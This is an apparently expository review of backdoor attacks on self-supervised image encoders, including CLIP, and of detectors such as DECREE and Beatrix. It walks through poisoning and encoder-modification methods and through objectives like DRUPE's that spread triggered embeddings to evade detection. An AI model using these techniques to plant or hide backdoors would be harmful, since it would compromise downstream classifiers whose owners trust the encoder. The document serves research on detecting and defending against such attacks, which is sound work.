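# Backdoor attacks that evade detectors for self-supervised image encoders

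## How image encoders are backdoored and where defenders look

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, so that pictures of similar things get nearby vectors. Self-supervised training produces an encoder from unlabelled pictures, which are plentiful, but it takes a lot of computation. Most users therefore download a trained encoder and train a small downstream classifier on its embeddings of their own labelled pictures. One encoder can be used in many classifiers whose owners know nothing about how it was made.

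A backdoor is a hidden rule inside an image encoder. Suppose a downstream classifier accurately sorts pictures into ten classes, including ships and trucks. When someone pastes a small white square into the corner of a ship picture, the classifier labels it "truck". It gives the same label to a horse or a bird with the square. The square is the trigger, and without it nothing looks wrong. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the ship and the truck to illustrate the attack. The fault is in the encoder, so the classifier fails even though its owner used correct labels and trained it cleanly.

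### What contrastive training rewards

Most of the encoders in this literature come from contrastive learning. The training program makes two altered copies of every picture, called views, by random cropping, blurring and similar augmentations. Two views of one ship form a positive pair, while a view of the ship and a view of some other picture form a negative pair. SimCLR, a widely used method, minimises this quantity for each positive pair (i, j):

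$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z is the vector that the network computes from a view, sim is cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the vectors for the two ship views move closer together and when the other vectors in the batch move away from them. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) calls the first effect alignment and the second uniformity, and notes that related methods such as BYOL and SimSiam rely on much the same mechanism despite their different designs.

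The formula uses no labels, but pictures of one class still tend to end up in one cluster. A small classifier on top is therefore enough, because it only has to draw boundaries between clusters. The classifier also inherits the encoder's backdoor, because it receives only the embedding and not the picture. If the encoder puts a ship with a white square where it puts trucks, a classifier that labels trucks correctly will label that ship a truck.

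### An attacker who controls the encoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) studied the most powerful attacker, one who trains or modifies the encoder and then distributes it. This training-control attacker could be the original provider or a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it. The attacker has some unlabelled images and at least one reference input, such as a picture of a truck from the web, but cannot see the downstream data or interfere with the downstream training.

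Write f for the clean encoder, f′ for the altered one, r for the reference truck, and x ⊕ e for a picture x with the trigger e pasted on. The attack asks for three similarities at once:

- f′(x) should stay close to f(x), so that ordinary pictures keep their embeddings and no accuracy test raises suspicion.
- f′(r) should stay close to f(r), so that the truck picture still looks like a truck.
- f′(x ⊕ e) should be close to f′(r), so that anything with the square lands on the truck.

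Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the downstream classifier assigns to the attacker's class. Jia and colleagues used a white square as the trigger and "truck" as the target class on STL10, a ten-class set of photographs, and measured an ASR of 99.73%. Accuracy on clean images was 76.18% with the backdoored encoder and 76.14% with the clean one. ASR should be compared with a baseline, because a classifier built on a clean encoder also assigns some triggered images to the target class. That baseline was 10.38% on STL10, about what chance would give with ten classes, and 37.53% on a set of house-number digits in which the target digit was the most common.

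Removing any of the three requirements weakened the attack. Without the pull towards the reference, the attack success rate fell to 9.48%, and without the anchor on the reference's own embedding it fell to 59.15%. Without the preservation of clean embeddings, clean accuracy fell to about 50% and the attack success rate to 9.09%, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the truck.

An attacker can tie triggered images to a reference image's point in the embedding space, but cannot control how someone else's classifier will label that point. Jia and colleagues tried three truck images as references, one at a time, and got attack success rates (ASRs) of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%; the classifier had misclassified the two that failed. Using all three together gave an ASR of 99.24%, so the weakness is easy to fix. The attack also worked on encoders that people use in practice. On STL10,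 its ASR was 99.99% with an ImageNet encoder released by Google and 99.81% with the image encoder of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions.

### An attacker who only supplies pictures

A data-poisoning attacker has much less control. She can only put pictures on the web and hope a scraper collects them. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a coloured patch onto about 650 pictures of the target class, then ran ordinary training. Those pictures made up half of the target class and 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The training used no labels, so the attack didn't need to change any.

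The reported results are counts of "false positives", meaning patched test pictures from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. These counts measure the attack's success and are unrelated to a detector's false-positive rate. Averaged over ten pairs of target and trigger, the count rose from 23 to 461 for encoders trained with MoCo v2 and from 15 to 1,442 for BYOL. The test set has 50 pictures per class, hence 4,950 from other classes, so the higher counts correspond to ASRs of roughly 9% and 29%, far below 99%. Results also varied widely between pairs. With BYOL, there were 3,682 false positives when the target was a gas mask and 289 when it was a vacuum cleaner.

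Saha and colleagues' revised hypothesis is that the attack works because a rigid patch looks nearly identical in both views of an image, which makes it easy for the network to detect, and because the patch appears only in images of the target class, so it becomes a sign of that class. Consistent with this, the poison had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older training methods that do not pull views together, although those encoders were also far less accurate. An earlier version of the paper attributed the attack to cropping. One view of a poisoned dog picture might contain the patch and the other only the dog, and pulling the two together would teach the network to associate the patch with dogs. A controlled test did not support this explanation. When the researchers put the patch in only one view, the MoCo v2 count dropped from 461 to 52.

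*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes two links that the backdoor depends on. The trigger connects the poisoned images to one another, and their ordinary content connects them to the target class. A trigger that is too faint fails to connect the images, while one that is too strong overwhelms their content and weakens the link to the class, so the attacker has to balance the two effects. As a result, the backdoor becomes entangled with what the encoder legitimately learned about the class.

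Image-text training gives the poisoner a more effective tool, the caption. CLIP-style training pulls a picture's embedding towards that of its caption, so the poisoned pictures can show anything as long as they carry the patch and their captions mention the target, such as trucks. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned 0.01% of a dataset of three million pairs, about 300 pictures, and reached an ASR of around 50% on zero-shot classifiers. A zero-shot classifier has no training of its own. It compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a truck" and picks the nearest. In the poisoned encoder, two unrelated pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. Several detectors look for this tight cluster of triggered pictures.

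Two of their side results ought to worry a defender. The attack stayed about equally strong with 300 poisoned pictures whether the dataset held 50,000 examples or three million. A zero-shot classifier could also be vulnerable when a trained classifier on the same encoder was not, so a clean result for one use does not show that the other is safe.

### Where a defender can look

An attacker can edit a finished encoder without changing its training data, in which case a search of the original training set would find nothing. If the attacker poisons the training data instead, the dataset contains evidence, but the encoder comes from an honest trainer, so a customer who checks only its source won't detect the attack.

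A customer who downloads an encoder can examine it directly, or build a downstream classifier and run an existing backdoor scanner on that. One such scanner, Neural Cleanse, uses trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest image change that makes the classifier assign other pictures to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small change, indicated by an anomaly index above 2. Jia and colleagues tested three classifiers that carried the *BadEncoder* backdoor and got indices of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, so none was flagged. Feng and colleagues got 2.18 for a classifier whose classes included the attacker's target, but 1.23 and 1.49 for two classifiers built on the same encoder for tasks without that class. A defender would thus have to guess the attacker's task in advance, and with zero-shot use there is no trained classifier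 to scan.

DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, was the first detector to work directly on the encoder. The defender needs the encoder's weights and a modest set of unlabelled images, ideally from the original training data, though a substitute set can work. She doesn't need to know the target. Another option, which takes more computation, is to train a second network to tell clean encoders from backdoored ones. Jia and colleagues adapted one such method, MNTD, and trained it on 200 clean and 200 backdoored encoders. Its average accuracy on six test encoders was 0.52, barely better than chance, though six is a very small test set and they acknowledge that more training examples might have helped.

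A defender who has clean images can also train a fresh encoder to imitate the suspect one on those images alone, without first testing the suspect encoder for a backdoor. Saha and colleagues did this with a quarter of their dataset, and false positives fell from 1,683 to 38. Clean accuracy also fell, from 50.1% to 44.6%, which is a large loss if the encoder was never backdoored.

Defenders can also inspect the training images, but only if they trained the encoder or at least have the dataset. Carlini and Terzis point out that manual review would cancel the savings that made uncurated data attractive, and that the automatic cleaning trainers already do is meant to remove duplicates and noise, not to provide security. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) presents PatchSearch, a method that searches for poisoned images automatically.

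Last, a defender can inspect inputs while the classifier is in use. This requires control of the running system and usually some clean images to define what is normal. Beatrix, for example, compares incoming images with the statistics of clean ones. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, because it is present in the attacker's image, but can't detect anything until the attacker uses it. Jia and colleagues tested a related defence, PatchGuard, which raises no alarm but limits how much any small region can affect the classifier's output. It cut the ASR on STL10 from 99.73% to 46.46%, but the accuracy it could certify against a patch the size of the trigger was zero on all three datasets.

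### Detection rates and two kinds of escape

A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored encoders it flags, or of triggered images if it works on inputs. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean encoders or clean images it flags. The two rates should be reported together, because a single accuracy figure can conceal both. When Jia and colleagues ran MNTD on ten clean and ten backdoored downstream classifiers, accuracy was 0.5 in all fifty repetitions. A detector would get the same accuracy by flagging every classifier, which puts both rates at 100%, or by flagging none, which puts both at 0%.

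When a backdoor evades a detector, it matters whether the attacker designed it to. Feng and colleagues tested their own detector, DECREE, against an adaptive attack, meaning one built with knowledge of the detector. DECREE looks for a small patch that makes image embeddings cluster together, so they added a term to the attack's objective that pushes the embeddings of triggered images apart. The altered encoder could evade DECREE, but the attack success rate (ASR) dropped because embeddings that are spread apart cannot all be close to the target's embedding.

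Out-of-scope evasion happens when an attack breaks one of the detector's assumptions, whether or not the attacker intended to evade it. DECREE assumes a trigger confined to a small region, and it missed CTRL, an attack from the year before whose faint trigger covers the whole image. It also missed the patch poisoning of Saha and colleagues, but because that attack was too weak. Feng and colleagues had designed DECREE to catch attacks with an ASR above 99%, and this one stayed below 10% in their test. The second miss is less serious than the first, but it still matters because the same poison averaged 29% with BYOL. An adaptive test at least measures how much ASR an attack loses by evading a detector, whereas CTRL's designers gave up nothing to evade DECREE, which did not yet exist when they chose their trigger.

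## DECREE and its authors' own evasion test

DECREE relies on a backdoored encoder producing nearly identical embeddings for pictures that carry the trigger. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 1,024 random pictures from CIFAR10, a ten-class set of 32×32-pixel photographs, by averaging the cosine similarity between the pictures' embeddings. Without a trigger, the average was 0.22 in a clean encoder and 0.24 in a backdoored one, so the measure barely distinguishes the two on ordinary pictures. When they pasted the trigger onto every picture, the average rose to 0.29 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one.

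The jump to 0.99 occurs because *BadEncoder* pulls the vectors of triggered images towards that of the reference image, and vectors close to one point are also close to each other. Feng and colleagues call this region a dense area. A defender can't look for it directly because she doesn't know the trigger, but she can search for any change to the input that gives unrelated pictures nearly identical vectors, and measure how large that change has to be. If a small patch is enough, something is probably wrong with the encoder.

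### The search for the smallest patch

This is trigger inversion without a target class. The program adjusts a pattern t and a mask a together. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, where 0 leaves the picture's own pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. A picture x with the candidate trigger stamped on it is

$$x' = (1-a)\odot x + a\odot t$$

and the program looks for

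$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \lVert a\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here f is the encoder, N is the number of pictures in a batch, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the patch's size. The formula defines a search for the smallest patch that gives all the stamped pictures nearly the same embedding.

The original paper mistakenly defines the mask as the fraction of each pixel that survives, rather than the fraction covered, and then minimises it. Taken literally, this would reward covering the whole picture, but the results make it clear enough that the covered fraction was meant to be minimised. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, reimplemented the detector and measured the size on one minus the surviving fraction, as in the formula above.

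Some mask works for every encoder, because a mask of all ones turns every picture into the same picture and pushes the similarity to 1. Encoders differ in how small the mask can be. DECREE therefore divides the size of the mask it finds by the largest size possible for that input, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

A CIFAR10 picture has 32 × 32 positions and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so the threshold corresponds to a mask of about 307 values. The default trigger, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, occupies 300 values, or 0.098 of the picture. The search usually finds a much smaller mask, averaging 114 values, or 0.037, over five encoders with this trigger. Even a 14 × 14 square, which covers 19% of the picture, led to an average of only 0.049. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger, which is then enough to set off the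 backdoor.

On larger pictures the relation reverses, and the mask is larger than the trigger. An input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the 0.1 threshold is about 15,053. The actual trigger on these pictures was a 24 × 24 square with 1,728 values, roughly 1% of the input, but the mask for one backdoored ImageNet encoder had a size of 7,932, more than four times as large. The score is therefore a poor estimate of the trigger's size. It measures how easily a patch can make an encoder's embeddings collapse, and the 0.1 threshold is a working convention.

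Feng and colleagues justify the 0.1 threshold partly on grounds of stealth. They reason that a patch covering more than a fifth of the picture would be too conspicuous for an attacker to want, and every patch they tried up to that size scored below 0.05. Colour affected the score more than size did. Green and purple squares averaged 0.082 and 0.081, more than twice the score of the white one. Both averages are below the threshold, but they cover five encoders, and a single encoder would not have to score far above average to exceed it.

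DECREE scanned an encoder in 15 to 20 seconds, whereas Neural Cleanse needed five to ten minutes per classifier, after more than an hour to train the classifier. The scan normally used 1,000 pictures, but using only 50 barely changed the score, from 0.037 to 0.034. DECREE also separated clean from backdoored CIFAR10 encoders when the defender had only STL10 pictures to use in the scan.

### The 444 encoders

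Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The backdoors had three targets: a priority road sign, the house-number digit "one" and a truck. Of the backdoored encoders, 225 were trained on CIFAR10, 36 were trained on ImageNet and 72 were CLIP encoders. The attacker had tied the trigger to an image in half of the CLIP encoders and to captions in the other half.

DECREE caught 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders (99.1%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones (1.8%). The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the detection threshold, was 0.998. This means that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder had a 99.8% chance of getting a smaller mask than a randomly chosen clean one.

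Both false alarms came from the 30 clean CIFAR10 encoders built on ResNet18, the smallest of the three architectures tested. All three misses came from a group of 12 CLIP encoders in which the trigger was tied to captions about the digit "one". Feng and colleagues attribute these misses to the attack's use of many captions, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one". Each caption has its own embedding, so the embeddings of triggered images cluster less tightly than they would around that of a single image. A slightly higher threshold would have separated these encoders from the clean ones, as the paper points out, but a defender would have to know beforehand to expect this kind of attack.

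The test deliberately included only strong attacks. Encoders with image targets had to produce an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% in the targeted downstream classifier. Encoders with caption targets had to have a z-score above 2.5. This score, from Carlini and Terzis, measures how much more similar unrelated images become when they all carry the trigger. The z-score requirement is awkward because it selects encoders by nearly the same property that DECREE searches for.

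A rule like this is reasonable, because a failed attack leaves the encoder clean for practical purposes. But backdoors become dangerous far below 99%, and a defender can infer little from the 99.1% detection rate about weaker backdoors, such as those produced by the patch poisoning of Saha and colleagues.

### An attack on the cluster

The adaptive attack that Feng and colleagues built against their own detector adds one term to the original attack's loss, L_atk, and minimises

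$$L_{\text{adapt}} = L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha\, S$$

where S is the average cosine similarity among triggered pictures and α is a weight. (The paper has a minus sign here because it defines the similarity term as a negative number.) With α at zero this is the ordinary attack, and a larger α pushes the triggered pictures further apart.

They trained ten ResNet18 encoders on CIFAR10 for each of four weights and averaged the results:

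| Weight α | Clean accuracy | ASR | Normalised mask size | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | yes |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | yes |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | no |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | no |

The target is a truck from STL10 in the appendix but the digit "one" in the main text, for what is evidently the same experiment. The truck is more likely to be correct, because the ASR in the main text is for STL10, which has no digits.

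At a weight of 1, the attack evades DECREE but loses about 30 points of ASR, and at a weight of 2 it loses almost 70. Feng and colleagues conclude that evading the detector while keeping a high ASR is quite difficult.

The conflict they point to, between spreading triggered pictures out and keeping them close to the target, can be quantified. Suppose the triggered embeddings are vectors of length 1 whose average cosine similarity to the reference is c. Their average similarity to each other, computed over all pairs as DECREE does, equals the squared length of their mean vector. That length can't be less than the mean vector's projection onto the reference, which is c, so the average similarity among triggered pictures is at least c². If c is 0.99, their average similarity to each other is at least 0.98, which leaves an attacker little room to evade DECREE by spreading them out.

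With a lower c, the same bound allows a much lower average similarity: 0.49 at c = 0.7, and 0.25 at c = 0.5, which is about what Feng and colleagues measured for ordinary pictures. Whether an attack can exploit a lower similarity depends on the downstream classifier. A triggered picture only has to fall on the truck side of the classifier's boundary, as varied real pictures of trucks do, and doesn't have to coincide with the reference truck.

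The adaptive attack kept the term that pulls every triggered picture onto the reference and added a second term that opposes it, so the drop in attack success rate (ASR) measures the conflict between the two terms. A high ASR might not require a tight cluster, but the adaptive attack didn't exploit this possibility. DRUPE, a later attack, scatters triggered pictures over a wider part of the target class.

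Even if the experiment's design is accepted, its results favor the attacker more than its conclusion suggests. The mask size crosses 0.1 somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 1, with no results in between. Linear interpolation between the two rows gives an ASR of about 87% at the crossing. That is only a guess from two points, but it would mean that evasion lowers the ASR by about 13 points instead of 30. The rows are also averages, whereas an attacker needs only one encoder that passes. DECREE's code is public and a scan takes seconds, so she could check each encoder before releasing one.

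A backdoor with an ASR of 69.9% is also serious, because the classifier labels about seven in ten triggered pictures "truck". Yet the encoders that evaded DECREE at this weight, and those at 93.6%, would probably not have qualified for the main evaluation under the 99% rule. The loss of nearly four points of clean accuracy is a more practical deterrent, but a customer would notice it only if she had a clean version of the encoder to compare.

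The experiment also covered only one architecture, one training set and one trigger. It didn't include CLIP, where the caption attacks had already produced looser clusters and three misses. Green or purple squares would have started closer to the threshold than white ones. More importantly, the attacker knew everything about DECREE but still used a patch, the one kind of trigger DECREE is built to find.

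### Triggers that are not patches

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE on other attacks in their appendix and reported its failures. DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, a data-poisoning attack with a patch trigger, which scored about 0.08. It missed Saha and colleagues' patch-poisoning attack and the whole-image attack CTRL, which both scored about 0.23. The example clean encoders in the appendix score between 0.11 and 0.19, so a threshold high enough to detect either attack would also flag clean encoders.

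They also tried two whole-image triggers from attacks on supervised classifiers. WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Invisible hides a different faint pattern in each picture. When they replaced the white square in *BadEncoder* with these triggers, the ASRs were 10.23% and 10.02%, which is chance level on STL10. The backdoor attacks had not worked, so there was nothing for DECREE to detect.

They explain that supervised training supplies a target label, which gives the network a strong hint about what to associate with the trigger. Contrastive training supplies only pairs, so a trigger without a distinct visible feature is too weak to form the link. *Towards Imperceptible Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) instead attributes the failure to augmentations, because these triggers resemble the alterations that training already applies to every picture. Neither trigger was designed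 for encoders, so their failure doesn't show that invisible triggers can't work on encoders in general. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) reports that a trigger designed for encoders achieves an average ASR of 99.09% and bypasses DECREE.

Borrowed triggers can also work under other training conditions. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) backdoored an encoder trained with DINO, another self-supervised method, using CIFAR100 images with altered labels. WaNet reached an ASR of 99.08%. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation, since the trigger had a label to attach to in this case.

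The same researchers ran DECREE on CLIP encoders, and their results complicate the idea that whole-image triggers are simply invisible to it. They trained two sizes of CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger and a caption with the word "banana". The normalised mask sizes were:

| Encoder | Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.7% | 30.1% |
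| Noise patch (BadNets) | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Noise over the whole image (Blended) | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Warping of the whole image (WaNet) | 9.2% | 4.4% |

All the backdoored encoders are below 10%, including those with whole-image triggers. This is probably because the attack still embeds triggered images close together, near the captions about bananas, and a small patch can move images into that region even when the attacker's trigger was noise or a warp. If so, a whole-image trigger is not enough to escape DECREE, and CTRL's score of 0.23 needs further explanation.

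*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* describes the masks of backdoored encoders as an order of magnitude smaller than those of clean ones. That is roughly right for the patch, but the WaNet mask in the smaller CLIP is 9.2%, against 14.7% for the clean encoder, and is less than one percentage point below the threshold of 0.1. Mask sizes also differ by a factor of two between the two clean encoders, so a fixed threshold is much stricter for one network than for the other. The researchers compared each suspect encoder with a clean one of the same architecture, which is a sensible precaution but requires a clean encoder that the defender can trust.

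DECREE did much worse against the attack by Jin and colleagues, which plants a backdoor, suppresses it before release, and relies on the customer's fine-tuning of the whole network to restore it. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. DECREE flagged none of five encoders with the suppressed backdoor and none of five after fine-tuning, when the attack success rate was 87%. It also flagged none of ten clean models.

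The first zero is unsurprising because the trigger sends almost no images to the target class before fine-tuning (the ASR was 0.01%), so there may be no dense area for a search to find. The second is more worrying because the backdoor is active by then. But Jin and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet50 that started from supervised ImageNet weights, which is fairly different from the encoders DECREE was made for. They also didn't include a *BadEncoder*-style encoder as a positive control, so the zeros could mean either that the attack evades DECREE or that the reimplementation is less sensitive than the original.

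DECREE has become a standard test for new attacks. *IPBA* (2025), an attack on encoders that several parties train jointly, and *DSBA* (2026), an attack with a stealthy dynamic trigger, both report that every mask DECREE recovered was above the published threshold of 0.1. The attacks' designers ran these tests themselves and had no incentive to tune DECREE to catch their attacks, as a defender might.

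## DRUPE and the hiding of triggered images among clean embeddings

In an encoder with the *BadEncoder* backdoor, the embeddings of triggered images cluster together, which DECREE uses to detect the backdoor, and lie far from those of clean images. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.1073 between the triggered and clean embeddings in one such encoder, more than 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean embeddings (0.0075).

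Triggered embeddings lie far from clean ones even though the attack pulls triggered pictures towards a real picture of, say, a truck, which should lie among other trucks. This is probably because the attack measures closeness by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so a triggered picture's vector can point the same way as the truck's and still be much longer. Tao and colleagues found that a few of the 512 coordinates exceeded 1.0 in triggered embeddings, while almost all stayed below 1.0 in clean ones, which fits this explanation.

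Their attack, DRUPE, is meant to remove both traces without weakening the backdoor much. Five of its six designers, including Feng, had also worked on DECREE, so they probably ran that detector correctly when they tested DRUPE against it.

### How Beatrix detects triggered pictures

Beatrix checks pictures one at a time while a classifier is running. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed it for supervised classifiers whose triggers differ from picture to picture. It reads the activations in one layer of the network as a matrix v, with a row for each channel (a detector of one kind of feature) and a column for each position in the picture. From this it computes Gram matrices of several orders p:

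$$G^{p} = \left(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

The powers apply to each entry separately. For p = 1, an entry is large if two channels respond strongly in the same places, and a higher p gives more weight to the strongest responses. Orders up to 4 were enough in their tests.

The defender supplies a few clean pictures of each class, usually 30. For every entry of the matrices, Beatrix computes the median over these pictures and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. A value within ten deviations of the median counts as normal. Any other value adds to the picture's score in proportion to how far it lies outside the normal range. The defender sets the cut-off from clean pictures, for example so that 99% of them score below it.

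Ma and colleagues also applied Beatrix directly to the embeddings of two encoders that Jia and colleagues had released with *BadEncoder*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 99.8% of triggered pictures with the ImageNet encoder and 100% with the CLIP encoder. An embedding is a single vector, so its Gram matrix consists of products of pairs of coordinates. A few unusually large coordinates therefore produce many unusually large entries, which may be why the method works so well.

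They tried to evade their own detector too, though only in supervised classifiers. They added a penalty to the attack's loss for any difference between the Gram matrices of triggered pictures and those of real pictures of the target class. On CIFAR10 the results were:

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered pictures caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
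| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

At a weight of 0.5, Beatrix misses almost half of the triggered pictures, while the attack still has an ASR of 94.6% and lowers clean accuracy by about three points. Beatrix did better on road signs, where it still caught 93.6% at the same weight. Ma and colleagues describe the decline in detection up to a weight of 0.5 as slight, and emphasise that a weight of 1 seriously damages the classifier.

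### The terms of DRUPE's objective

DRUPE's attacker has the same resources as *BadEncoder*'s, and the trigger is again a small white square. As before, f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered one and x ⊕ e a picture with the trigger. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L = \lambda\,\frac{d}{\sigma} \;-\; A \;+\; R \;+\; \alpha S \;-\; T \;-\; U$$

where λ and α are weights. Training pushes down the terms with a plus sign and pushes up those with a minus sign.

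**Distance and spread (d/σ).** The Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points measures how far the points of one must move, at the least, to form the other. It is expensive to compute in 512 dimensions, so Tao and colleagues use a sliced version. They project both clouds onto a random line, where the best match simply pairs the points in order, and combine the results from M such lines:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\int_0^1 \left|F_c^m(z)-F_b^m(z)\right|^2 dz\right)^{1/2}$$

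F_c and F_b give the positions of the clean and the triggered points along line m, in order.

Minimising d alone doesn't work well, because the encoder can reduce it by contracting all its embeddings. The triggered pictures are then closer to the clean ones in absolute terms but are still outliers. DRUPE therefore divides d by σ, the spread of the clean embeddings. If every embedding shrinks by half, d and σ both halve, so the ratio doesn't change.

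**Reference inputs (A and R).** *BadEncoder* produces one dense area even when it has three reference pictures. Training may pull a triggered picture towards one reference and later towards another, which drags the references together. DRUPE first expands the reference set by randomly cropping and recolouring each picture. Term A keeps these variants close to where the clean encoder put them, and term R keeps variants of different originals apart. The attack can then aim at embeddings that roughly cover the target class, instead of something close to a single point as in *BadEncoder*.

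**Attraction to the nearest reference (T).** This term creates the backdoor:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\max_{r}\;\cos\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)$$

Because of the maximum, each of the N triggered images only has to move toward the reference it is already closest to. The attack works wherever in the target class an image lands, and shorter moves disturb the encoder less.

The repulsion term, S, is the average similarity among triggered images. Feng and colleagues added the same quantity to the loss in their adaptive test of DECREE.

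**Clean behaviour (U).** U is the average similarity between f′(x) and f(x) for clean pictures, as in *BadEncoder*.

The c² limit that constrained Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack applies in DRUPE only to pictures that share a reference, where c is their average similarity to it. Suppose triggered pictures form k equal groups, each sitting exactly on its own reference, and the references have similarity s to each other. With many pictures, the average similarity is

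$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,s}{k}$$

The value is 1 with one group. With three groups whose references point in unrelated directions (s = 0), it is only 0.33, even though every picture coincides with a reference. The attraction and the repulsion therefore conflict less with three groups.

### Results against Beatrix and DECREE

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with *BadEncoder* on nine combinations of training set and downstream task. On average, the similarity among triggered images fell from 0.96 with BadEncoder to 0.39 with DRUPE, close to the 0.31 for clean images. The relative distance d/σ fell from 12.27 to 0.77. ASR fell only from 99.0% to 97.7%, and clean accuracy from 81.3% to 80.5%. With a CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 as the downstream task, DRUPE had an ASR of 96.7%. In Feng and colleagues' test with the same two datasets, the ASR was 69.9% at the first weight that evaded DECREE.

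DRUPE's training minimises both the similarity and the relative distance directly, so the lower numbers mostly show that the optimisation worked. It's also hard to judge how normal a relative distance of 0.77 is, because the paper's tables don't include the distance for real pictures of the target class alone. Those pictures would also lie some distance from the comparison set, which contains clean pictures of all kinds.

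The detectors provide a more independent test. Tao and colleagues also ran them on two older attacks, which they adapted from supervised classifiers. WB minimises the Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered embeddings. AdvEmbed trains a second network to tell the two apart and trains the encoder to fool it. For encoders trained on CIFAR10, the results were:

| Attack | Similarity among triggered pictures | Relative distance | ASR | Triggered pictures flagged by Beatrix | Encoders flagged by DECREE |
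|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | 0.99 | 12.95 | 99.3% | 987 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| WB | 0.97 | 1.98 | 98.6% | 121 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 0.98 | 2.67 | 94.9% | 0 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 0.34 | 0.92 | 97.2% | 80 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

Beatrix flagged about 5% of clean pictures in each test. Its accuracy fell from 97% on *BadEncoder* to 52% on DRUPE, where it flagged 8.0% of triggered pictures and 4.7% of clean ones. With an encoder trained on STL10, it flagged a slightly smaller share of triggered pictures (3.5%) than of clean ones (4.4%), so a flag was almost no evidence that a picture contained the trigger.

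Beatrix flagged none of the triggered images from AdvEmbed, although it should have flagged about 50 if they looked just like clean ones. The triggered images apparently looked more normal than clean ones, which a defender with a large batch of inputs might be able to notice.

DECREE flagged no clean encoders and none of the ten DRUPE encoders. Tao and colleagues report only these counts, not the mask sizes, so it isn't clear whether DRUPE clears the threshold of 0.1 by a wide or narrow margin.

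### Whether an attack has to remove both traces

Removing the distance between triggered and clean embeddings isn't enough to evade every detector. WB and AdvEmbed both evaded Beatrix, but their triggered embeddings stayed clustered, and DECREE detected every encoder. In an ablation that kept DRUPE's distance term but replaced the rest with *BadEncoder*'s losses, the similarity among triggered images rose back to 0.98 or 0.99, and DECREE's accuracy returned to 100%. The ASR stayed within one point of the full attack's on all three downstream tasks, so spreading out the triggered embeddings had little effect on the attack's success.

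There is less evidence that scattering alone would fail. The paper includes an ablation without the distance constraint, but its accuracies, ASRs and distances match the *BadEncoder* results to the last digit on all three tasks, so it seems to remove everything that DRUPE adds. The paper has no results for an encoder that scatters triggered pictures but leaves them far from clean ones. Beatrix would plausibly catch such an encoder, but this is unproven.

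Another experiment suggests that evading Beatrix depends less on the distance than the paper implies. Tao and colleagues tried a simpler attack that makes the lengths of triggered vectors similar to those of clean ones. The relative distance fell only from 12.95 to 5.43 with road signs as the task, yet this attack also evaded Beatrix. Beatrix may mainly detect the few very large coordinates, in which case an attacker can evade it by suppressing them, without blending the triggered vectors into the clean distribution.

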